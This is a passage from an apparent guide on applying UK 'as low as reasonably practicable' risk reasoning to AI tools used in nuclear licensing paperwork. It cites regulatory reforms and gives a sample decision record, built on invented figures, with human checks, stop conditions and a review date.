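ALARP applies most directly to organisations that run hazardous operations, such as reactors, railways and oil platforms. Car makers answer mainly to vehicle approval and product safety law. The rule may also change. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) notes that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. The government expects to finish its nuclear reforms by the end of 2027, but *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some clarifications of how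 to define risk were more than 90 days late in September.

A new definition could matter if use C misses one more hazard in 100, because the threshold then ranges from £500 to £5,000 depending on the factor. It would matter little if use C misses 17 more, because the threshold of £294 is too low even without a factor. The United States is moving in the same direction on radiation. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) describes a July proposal to drop the requirement that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", though that rule deals with exposure, not how engineers analyse hazards.

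### The decision record

ONRSR notes that Australian rail law requires operators to record why they selected or rejected each control they considered. A company can do the same for AI tools, with one page for each use, including the uses it refuses. If it refused use C, for instance, it would record the £294 threshold and the trial result that would lead it to reconsider.

Stop conditions work best when someone outside the project can observe them. Anyone can see that a checklist is unfinished, which makes that condition easier to apply than "stop if quality falls." The review should take place on the planned date even if nothing has gone wrong, because reviewers can change their habits without anyone reporting it. The example below covers use A and continues with the invented figures.

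| Decision record | Use A, approved for 15 chapters |
|---|---|
| Use | The tool moves approved safety analyses into the licence application's layout. It may not add, summarise or reinterpret content. |
| Check | A program extracts every value and condition from the approved analysis. An engineer who didn't run the tool finds each one in the new chapter and ticks it off. Allow 30 hours per chapter. |
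| Evidence | In a trial on three past chapters, the tool made about five errors per chapter, and reviewers caught all 29 errors planted in other drafts. The 95% catch rate for real errors is still an assumption. Expected saving: 60 hours per chapter over 15 chapters, or a loss if fewer than four go ahead. |
| Stop condition | Stop if anyone finds a wrong safety limit after approval, if an engineer signs off a chapter with an unfinished checklist, or if the supplier changes the model before the company has retested it. Recheck every chapter converted since the last clean test. |
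| Review date | After the fifth chapter or on 1 June 2027, whichever comes first. The reviewer compares actual hours with the estimate and names anyone who has proposed shortening the check. |
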